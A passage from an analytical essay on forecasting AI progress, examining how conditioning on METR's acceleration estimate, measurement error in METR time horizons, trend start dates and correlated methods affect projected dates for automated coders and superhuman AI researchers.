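Forecasters can check such a claim against evidence they did not use for filtering. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An AI could have ordinary research taste and still fall short of that, so this evidence does not rule out that AI already chose experiments as well as a typical researcher, but it hardly suggests it. If AI did not, the filter has kept runs that reach 1.7x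 in a different way from the real world, and their later course is a poor guide to what comes next.

The forecast can be tested soon, because half of the surviving runs reach SAR by February 2027. If SAR has not arrived by the end of that month, the forecaster must discard those runs too, and the new median will be the date that is now the 75th percentile.

Conditioning on 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster's model puts the current acceleration from AI at around 1.25x, with a 4% chance of 1.7x or more. She then sees a measurement of 1.7x with an 80% range from 1.24x to 2.5x, which is close to what METR's figures imply. If the errors in both are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, her best estimate should rise to just under 1.4x, and the chance that the true acceleration is at least 1.7x should rise from 4% to only 7%. Keeping only the runs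 at 1.7x changes the forecast far more because it discards the probability the model gave to 1.7x.

That may be the right choice for someone who trusts METR and no longer trusts the model's forecast for 2026. But the same parameters produce the model's results for the present and for the next year, so rejecting the first while relying on the second is awkward. Someone defending this choice has to argue that the model was wrong about when the feedback loop would become strong but is right about what happens after that.

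### Why an earlier reading made the dates later

Lifland and colleagues also filtered on two observations at once, 1.7x in November 2026 and 1.2x in May. The dates for SAR became later, which may seem odd because 1.2x in May is further evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

The second observation fixes how fast the acceleration was growing. Runs that matched only the November figure had typically been growing faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, so the May reading removes many of the steepest runs.

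An invented example shows the size of the effect. As with coding uplift, we assume that the acceleration minus one grows exponentially, and we calculate when the total acceleration reaches 5x.

| Acceleration in May 2026 | Acceleration in November 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Reaches 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.3x | 1.7x | 4.9 months | November 2027 |

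All three histories have the same November figure, but a difference of 0.1 in the May figure moves the date by three or four months, and nobody can measure AI's contribution to a company's progress to within 0.1. Mowshowitz gives this sensitivity as a reason for caution in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on thezvi. He writes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can make a dramatic difference to when things happen. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR had appeared by the end of 2028, even though nobody had slowed AI down.

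The May reading also helps distinguish a steep climb that has just begun from a gentler one that began earlier, since a single value of 1.7x fits either. The version with two observations is therefore better grounded, provided the May figure is roughly right and its errors are independent of those in the November figure. An error could affect both figures. For example, both are too high if Anthropic's normal pace was faster than METR assumed.

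### The link between acceleration and arrival

Filtering on today's acceleration narrows the forecast for SAR only because the two go together in the simulated runs. In the simplest case, where both have bell-shaped distributions and a straight-line relation, the effect depends on their correlation across runs, ρ:

revised spread = original spread × √(1 − ρ²)

shift in the date = ρ × original spread × surprise

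The spread is the standard deviation of the arrival date, and the surprise is how many standard deviations the observation lies above the model's prediction. An observation with a 4% chance of being matched or exceeded has a surprise of about 1.75. If the original spread is three years and the correlation is −0.8, this surprise moves the forecast 4.2 years earlier and reduces the spread to 1.8 years. With a correlation of −0.3, the forecast moves about 1.6 years earlier and the spread falls only to 2.9 years.

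No company has yet built an SAR, so researchers can't estimate this correlation from real cases, as they would in most statistical work. It comes entirely from the equations and parameter ranges the modelers chose. More runs will estimate it more precisely but won't show whether it holds outside the model. If it doesn't, the narrowing is spurious, however accurate METR's measurement was.

The link could fail if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI research time is split equally between coding and choosing experiments, done one after the other, then making coding 5.7 times as fast speeds up research as a whole by only 1.7x. Even infinitely fast coding would raise this only to 2x, so a 1.7x speedup would mean that AI has nearly exhausted what it can contribute by coding. But if AI is improving at both kinds of work, the same 1.7x could come early in a period of rapidly increasing speedups.

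The AI Futures Model allows for such limits because it treats coding and research taste separately. But both improve as effective compute grows, so a run with high acceleration today will tend to have good research taste soon. A forecaster who thinks taste will lag far behind coding should expect a weaker link.

METR's study offers some support for a strong link. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. But it was not confident about bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. The redaction limits public access to the evidence that bears most directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

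### Runs from the tail

If an observation has a probability of 4%, about 40 of 1,000 simulated runs will match it. If half of those 40 reach the milestone by some date, the margin of error on that 50% estimate is around 15 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, about 400 match and the margin falls to five points. More computing time easily solves this part of the problem.

A forecaster usually thinks hardest about the middle of a parameter's range, then adds tails to allow for being wrong. The exact shape of those tails usually hardly affects the forecast. But after filtering on a rare event, nearly all the surviving runs come from the tails, so their shape matters much more. Running more simulations does not change this.

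Suppose a model can produce a large acceleration by late 2026 in two ways. In one, AI acquires good research taste early, and SAR follows within a year. In the other, AI is exceptionally useful for coding but has poor taste, and progress levels off. The forecaster initially gave the first 3% and the second 1%. After observing the acceleration, she should give them 75% and 25%. If she had started with 1% for both, she should now give them 50% each. Few people could say whether something so unlikely should get 1% or 3%, and before the observation the choice would have made almost no difference.

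Leaving a possible future out of the model altogether is a worse problem, because filtering can't give weight to a future that appears in no runs. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. If the model can't simulate a company speeding up for a year and then slowing back down, AI will be the cause of the acceleration in every surviving run, and nearly all of those runs will probably show further acceleration.

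The figure of under 4% came from Kokotajlo's version of the model. An acceleration of 1.7x was rarer in the other versions, so filtering them would rely on an even smaller part of the parameter ranges.

### When filtering widens a forecast

Slow progress can widen a forecast that has a long right-hand tail. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 runs, of which 950 reach the milestone between 2028 and 2032 and 50 are spread between 2035 and 2075. Her 80% range is under four years wide. After a year of slow progress, she discards 900 early runs that don't match the data and keeps all the late ones. With 50 early runs and 50 late ones left, her 80% range stretches from about 2029 to 2067.

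Filtering on fast progress has the opposite effect. It first removes the runs with scattered late dates and leaves runs whose dates are close together, so the forecast tends to look precise even when the measurement behind it is poor.

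## How accurately the trend is measured

Each point on METR's time-horizon chart is an estimate, and the effect of its error on a forecast depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random error differs from one AI to the next. For example, METR has few long tasks, and one AI may happen to be good at them while another is bad at them. This scatters the points around the trend line and widens the forecast's range.

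Systematic error affects many systems in the same way. If the people METR timed were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The trend line would be too high, but its slope, and so the doubling time, would be right. An error that grew as AI improved would make the slope and doubling time wrong too.

### Fitting a curve to each AI

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined the logistic curve behind each horizon in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note that METR published in March 2026. If we rearrange the curve so that the 50% horizon h appears directly, the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t is

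p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 but only about a tenth if b is 0.6, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

A computer finds the h and b that make the observed results most probable. METR's tasks come in about 80 families of related tasks. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, which leaves only a few at any given length. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals include this uncertainty.

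Running each AI more times on the same tasks would do little to reduce this uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs in October 2026 and found that in 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates the fitted curve predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. A second attempt at a task therefore adds little information to the first, and METR would learn much more from new tasks.

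The shape of the curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. The curve puts the chance of failing a very short task near zero, yet AI does occasionally fail such tasks. A few of these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Barry demonstrated this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

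Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also made the curves too shallow by mistake, because it penalised steep slopes (a technique called regularisation). The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raise those of strong ones, so it made the trend steeper as well as shifting it. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%, but this has little effect on the trend's slope. If the last system on a two-year trend drops by 20% and the first stays where it was, six doublings become 5.7, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2.

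Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A logistic curve with one slope for all AIs best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to. He also estimated how several other choices affect the results for recent AIs.

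| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | lower for most recent AIs |
| Correcting for noise in human times | about 30% lower (possibly 0–60%) | about 20% higher (possibly 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |

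Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7 when only private tasks are counted, almost entirely because this excludes RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the result simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon.

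Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so a distribution centred on METR's published value for a recent AI is probably centred somewhat too high. The changes overlap, though, so applying them all in full would overcorrect. Barry found that reasonable choices generally give estimates within METR's very wide confidence intervals.

### How long the tasks take people

METR also has to estimate the length of each task. According to Barry, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of the tasks, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4.

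Errors of this size inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs, because the tasks METR lists as the longest are disproportionately those whose length it has overestimated. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave the 30% reduction in the table. The range is wide because the method extrapolates beyond any data he could have.

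Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, but those who failed would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Multiplying this by Barry's 30% reduction gives 90% to 103% of the published horizon, so the two nearly cancel.

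The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but leave the doubling time unchanged.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. METR would then be underestimating the length of those tasks and the horizons of recent AIs, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

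### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In their simpler model, difficulty can rise with human time along any smooth curve f that never falls, as long as the curve is the same for every AI:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The fuller model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and it accounts for similarities among related tasks and among repeated runs.

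Both models gave nearly the same result. The typical difficulty of METR's tasks for an AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time they take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

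To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and tested its predictions on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better on all 12 than the logistic curve with one shared slope, which had done better than METR's usual version on 11. Barry had also tried flexible curves, without success, probably because he fitted a separate one to each AI.

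The improvement comes largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. All the models give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so a forecaster who starts from today's leading system would barely change the starting point. The finding matters more for interpreting past progress. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and the AIs that first reached 15 minutes had improved on it by less than the chart suggests.

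Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found a reason to trust METR's trend. Their fuller model gives each AI an ability score, α, that has no connection to hours or minutes. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may in effect show ability on its task suite, with labels in human time that are only roughly right.

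For a forecaster, this makes the steady rise more credible and a target such as "167 hours" less credible. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Even the ability scores are on a scale set by the choice of statistical model. If he is right, an exponential rise in the measure may not mean that the underlying ability is rising exponentially.

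### The dispute over 80% horizons

Forecasts of the Automated Coder often use the 80% horizon, because a company is unlikely to replace its engineers with an AI that fails half the time. It is also the figure statisticians disagree about most. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, claimed that METR overstates the 80% horizon roughly tenfold.

Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task picked at random. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of average tasks of some length, but a third of the tasks are easier and a third are harder by the same amount. If it succeeds on 99% of the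 easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, its overall success rate is only 65%. Its marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than its typical one.

The typical and marginal horizons agree at a 50% success rate, because easier tasks raise the average success rate as much as harder ones lower it. At 80%, easier tasks have little room to raise the average, so the marginal horizon is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. He argued that METR was calculating something close to the typical horizon, while users care about the marginal one.

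Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of a given length, hard and easy together, and never calculates an average difficulty. The variation in difficulty is already in the data and makes the curve shallower. Kwa pointed out that for the newest system in the comparison, which he thought was Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and METR's horizon was 42. If METR were calculating the typical horizon, the two figures should have been close.

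Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical. He still did not accept that it was marginal, because his own method requires averaging explicitly over the range of difficulties. He thought the figure might be "something else entirely".

It was still unclear why Moss's marginal horizon for the same system was only about 5 minutes. Barry had built a similar Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons for recent AIs about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because the human times for some tasks are only estimates. By his rough count, people had completed just 5 of the 30 longest tasks. Moss's model treats an error in an estimated time as a real difference in difficulty, which makes difficulty look more variable and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry's model handles the estimated tasks separately.

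Barry's explanation is plausible, and his later tests of other curves also suggest that METR's 80% horizons are too short, if anything. Moss himself came to think that results for 80% horizons depend mostly on the statistician's starting assumptions. A tenfold overstatement therefore looks unlikely. But careful analysts have produced estimates from 5 minutes to nearly an hour and a half for roughly the same system, so a published 80% horizon cannot be assumed to be accurate to within a factor of two.

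### The top of the task suite

A horizon is easiest to measure when an AI passes some tasks and fails longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The interval for its horizon ran up to 66 hours, although the suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. Above 30 hours, the estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve, with no tasks to check it against. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the result "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact.

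The problem grew worse with the next leading system, Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it to its chart in May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and regarded values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had. A forecaster who filters simulated futures on such a result should keep every one with a horizon of 16 hours or more, because keeping only those near 16 hours would wrongly discard those with the fastest progress.

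METR's update of 20 November 2026 addressed the ceiling by adding new tasks. Newsroom America reports that some are more open-ended, and that METR estimates others would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months makes it less likely that the acceleration Lee questioned was an artefact. However, the title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, ends "and are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to time, so METR is likely to depend more on estimated task lengths, which are the noisiest part of its data.

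In one of the open-ended tasks, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If METR fitted a single horizon to both coding tasks and tasks like this one, the result would depend on how many of each it included.

Replacing the tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed this to the new tasks having a slightly different range of difficulty, and considered the change worth making for a better suite. But a forecaster who compared doubling times from before and after the switch would have seen an apparent speedup of a fifth in AI progress that came only from the change in tasks. The same could happen with the November update, unless the comparison uses older AIs that METR has tested on the new tasks.

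### How far the errors move a date

Under the threshold formula, a given correction to the present horizon shifts the arrival date by the same amount for every target. The following table assumes that horizons double every four months.

| Correction to the present horizon | Size | Change in arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the regularisation penalty | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months later |
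| Another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 months later |
| Noise in human times | about 30% lower (possibly 0–60%) | about 2 months later (possibly 0–5) |
| Failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.4–2.2 months earlier |
| Human times all too long or too short | factor of 2.3 | 4.8 months either way |
| 80% horizon overstated tenfold | 90% lower | 13 months later |

METR's current figures already include the correction for regularisation, so applying it again would count it twice. Apart from the disputed tenfold error, none of these errors moves a date by more than about five months. In Moss's own model, the typical and marginal horizons differ by more than a factor of ten. With steady exponential growth, using the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

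An error in the level of the measured horizons doesn't change the forecast date if the forecaster has set the target on the same scale. For example, a forecaster might decide that an Automated Coder needs a horizon 1,000 times that of the best current AI. If METR has overstated all horizons twofold, the present level and the target are both twice too high, and reaching the target still takes about ten doublings. The error matters when the target comes from another source, such as the observation that new employees become useful after about a month.

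The effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance to the target. From a horizon of one working week (40 hours), a work-month is about two doublings away and 125 work-years is about 12.6. The 20-day difference in doubling time between METR's two suites shifts the projected date for a work-month by about six weeks and the date for 125 work-years by more than eight months. An error of 10% in a four-month doubling time, the most that ErnestScribbler's variations allow, shifts those dates by less than a month and about five months, respectively.

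None of these figures covers tasks longer than those METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian warn that, for longer tasks, difficulty could rise unusually slowly with human time, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or unusually quickly. The range from 2 to 30 minutes is a factor of 15, or 3.9 doublings. If there were a similar flat stretch between one work-week and 125 work-years, and AI's ability kept growing at its recent pace, AI would cross it almost at once and the later date would come up to 16 months sooner. A steep stretch would delay that date, and the existing data put no limit on the delay.

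## Choosing observations and counting them once

Even if METR measured every horizon perfectly, forecasters would still have to choose which horizons to fit a line to. METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same series, depending on the year the line starts. The dates below come from applying each doubling time to a horizon of one working week (40 hours) in September 2026.

| Line starts in | Doubling time | 1 work-month | 125 work-years |
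|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | October 2027 | mid-2033 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about June 2027 | early 2031 |
| 2024 | 89 days | March 2027 | autumn 2029 |

The choice of starting year moves the nearer date by seven months and the distant one by nearly four years.

### Where the line starts

Starting a trend line earlier adds more systems to the fit, but it also includes years when companies trained AI differently. If companies release systems at a steady rate, the standard error of the slope is proportional to 1/L^1.5, where L is the length of the period. The standard error is then about 6.5 times as large with two years of data as with seven. The real difference is smaller, because companies release more systems now than they did in 2019.

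Choosing the start date after looking at the data adds a bias. Suppose growth has been steady, and a forecaster tries five start dates. Each gives an estimate of the growth rate with a standard error of 20%, and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 because the periods overlap. If she keeps the fastest estimate, she will overstate growth by about 13% on average. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, because it is calculated as if she had fixed the date in advance.

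The bias is worse when a remarkable new system prompted the analysis. *Over eight months of progress in two* covers only the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The post converts the rise in ECI over that period to 2.86 doublings, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Its estimates of the doubling time range from 0.7 to 1.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out five months later with a reported horizon of about 40 hours, less than half what the post had estimated for Mythos Preview.

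Trends sometimes change, and a forecaster can justify fitting a new trend line if she has evidence of a change besides the bend in the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a break to April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose 90% faster. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

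OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. Reasoning models could still explain the break. If they caused a sudden jump in scores, a fit made of two joined lines would have to bend before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. The break is probably real, but its exact date is unreliable.

Epoch AI also tried separating systems by kind instead of by date. Across the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Sorting systems this way gives a forecaster less freedom to put the break wherever growth looks steepest. However, reasoning models are also newer, so the two approaches overlap. Several other upward-bending curves fit individual measures well, and Epoch AI concluded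 that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The best evidence that the trend changed in 2024 comes from systems that did not exist when METR first suggested the change. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned, based on a handful of systems, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Later systems have roughly kept to that pace, so a forecaster in late 2026 has good reason to prefer the trend line that starts in 2024 to the one that starts in 2019.

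### Which systems to include

Epoch AI's headline trend follows the best score at each date. This suits a milestone such as the Automated Coder, which depends on what the leading company has. A trend line fitted to every release would also include small, cheap models not built to set records.

But when several systems are about equally good, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. If the typical error is a factor of 1.5, the best of two equal systems will appear about 1.26 times as good as it is, and the best of four about 1.5 times. Going from two equal systems to four would therefore add a quarter of a doubling to the trend without any real progress. That error is small over six doublings but large over one or two.

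Combining companies' revenue can also create an acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of this came from Anthropic, which had been growing 10x a year while OpenAI grew 3x to 4x, so its share of the total rose each year. If one company grows 10x a year and another 3.5x, and the faster one starts with 10% of their combined revenue, the total will grow 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

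The choice of systems also affected METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing in autumn 2026. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, thezvi reports. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

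METR gave two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own scores the better guide.

The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with other selections of models and suspected that the Mythos models were a one-off jump followed by somewhat faster growth. When the fit included a jump, growth after Mythos was 1.63x the earlier rate, or 1.69x if the faster growth began ten weeks later. These are informal fits to a few points with wide error bars, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the acceleration.

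The last column below estimates AI's contribution by applying METR's rough guess of 80% to each figure, although METR made that guess only for Anthropic's current acceleration.

| Models and method | Total acceleration | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x | about 1.6x |
| Anthropic, with them | 1.9x | about 1.7x |
| Anthropic, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63x to 1.69x | 1.5x to 1.6x |
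| All developers | 1.4x | about 1.3x |

A contribution of 1.3x would be at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, so the surprise that led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecast depends partly on looking only at Anthropic.

There is a good case for including unreleased models, because companies use them for their own research and a forecaster who waits for their release sees progress late. But she should date every model by the same event, such as completion or release. Suppose scores rise 29 points a year and a company releases each model two months after finishing it. If she dates older models by release and the newest by completion, she overstates the last year's rise by nearly five points, or 17%.

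She should also check whether the extra points are separate systems. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, each pair should count as little more than one observation.

### Using the same evidence twice

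The forecaster from the earlier example tripled her odds of an Automated Coder before 2030 after learning that horizons were doubling every four months, which raised her probability from 30% to 56%. If she then reads an article about the same doubling time and triples her odds again, she will reach 79%, even though the article contains no new evidence.

The mistake is harder to notice when the evidence influenced her starting point. If she had already seen METR's chart when she chose 30%, updating on it even once counts it twice. She needs to start from the probability she would have given without the chart, which is hard to reconstruct once she has seen it.

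In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used one evaluation twice. P-Zero Research had tested AI's research taste, and the results led Lifland to raise two parameters in the AI Futures Model. They also influenced the values his colleague Brendan Halstead chose. Halstead then cited the same results as a reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner than the model predicted. This may be legitimate, because those parameters mainly affect what happens after AI automates coding. But Halstead's adjustment should include only what the results imply about coding that the parameters don't already reflect.

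A forecaster can also count a speed-up twice by adding it to a trend that already includes it. Suppose horizons double every four months, and AI is already making progress 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Without AI's help, the doubling time would be five months. If she treats four months as the unassisted doubling time and then applies the 1.25x speed-up, she gets 3.2 months. Over the 12.6 doublings from a working week to 125 work-years, this error makes the forecast date ten months too early.

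Until August, the AI Futures Model contained a version of this error. To simplify the calculation, it assumed that today's pace was what people would have achieved without AI. The assumption was nearly true when AI contributed little, but it made the forecasts too early once AI contributed more. Anyone who extrapolates Anthropic's doubled pace should add only the acceleration AI provides beyond what it already provided in October.

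### Averaging estimates that share errors

Forecasters often use several methods and become more confident when the results agree. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the methods would go wrong together. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

The average of five independent estimates, each with variance σ², has a variance of 0.2σ². If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the average is 0.76σ², so the five are worth about 1.3 independent estimates. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 12 months, averaging the five correlated estimates reduces it to 10.5 months, compared with 5.4 months if they were independent. Adding more methods with the same correlation would never bring the variance below 0.7σ².

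The effect on a forecast is similar. Suppose a forecast starts with a standard deviation of 24 months, and new estimates point to an earlier date. A single estimate should move the forecast 80% of the way to that date. Five independent estimates should move it 95% of the way, but five correlated ones should move it only 84%.

Shared errors also make estimates closer to each other than to the truth. When the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the typical scatter among the estimates is only 55% of their typical error. A forecaster who judges the estimates' accuracy by how closely they agree will be overconfident.

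### The simple extrapolations of November 2026

In their November revision, Lifland and colleagues dated the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) with five simple methods as well as the filtered model.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | recent pace of AI progress; taste parameters from a simplified AI Futures Model |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work |
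| Automation levels | late 2027 | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks |
| Uplift per ECI point | December or July 2027 | ECI growth; staff's estimates, or an assumption about when automation began |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | an assumed feedback loop in software research |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues linearly at its recent pace. The result is September or July, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. The labour-uplift method assumes steady exponential growth. Lifland and colleagues think this may be too slow, but they also think staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

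The calculation of uplift per ECI point assumes that each point now increases research speed by more than it used to, and extrapolates that change. It gives December 2027 if staff's estimates are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. The model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could speed up its own development, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating AI research without faster growth in hardware. A forecaster who doubts this can't average Davidson's date with the others as though it were unconditional.

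Four of the five dates fall in 2027, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence. The labour-uplift method and the December version of uplift per ECI point both use staff's estimates. The recent acceleration in benchmark scores affects both the research-taste method and uplift per ECI point. If something other than AI caused more of that acceleration than METR thought, both would give dates that are too early. Hiring could be one such cause. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

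The labour-uplift method relies least on benchmark scores and gives the latest date, mid-2028. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the date as an outlier among four better-supported results.

The research-taste date is also not an independent check on the filtered model's date of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues used the filtered runs to help judge which parameter values were plausible in the simpler method, and METR's estimate of the speed-up informs both methods. Todd, quoted on thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that AI might almost fully automate the company's research by the end of 2027. He remarked that this agreed with other methods, but Lifland and colleagues had also used Anthropic's data.

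Placing each of the five dates at the middle of its stated period gives a standard deviation of about four and a half months. If the errors were independent, the average of the dates would have a standard error of two months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the same scatter would imply a standard error of about seven months. The 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation, but independence is clearly the wrong assumption.

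### Agreement among three methods in August

Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had added two methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. Its original method used time horizons. One of the new methods extrapolates coding uplift, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at AC. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be in spring 2030. With 4x, the average in an Anthropic survey from April 2026, it would be September 2027.

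The evidence for the doubling time came from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gave 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

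The surveys measured different things. The 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. If the geometric mean in the earlier survey had been 1.5x, the adjusted doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5.

The group modeled revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, about a year's progress. Because the group expected growth to slow, its median estimate for the current rate was 5x to 7x a year.

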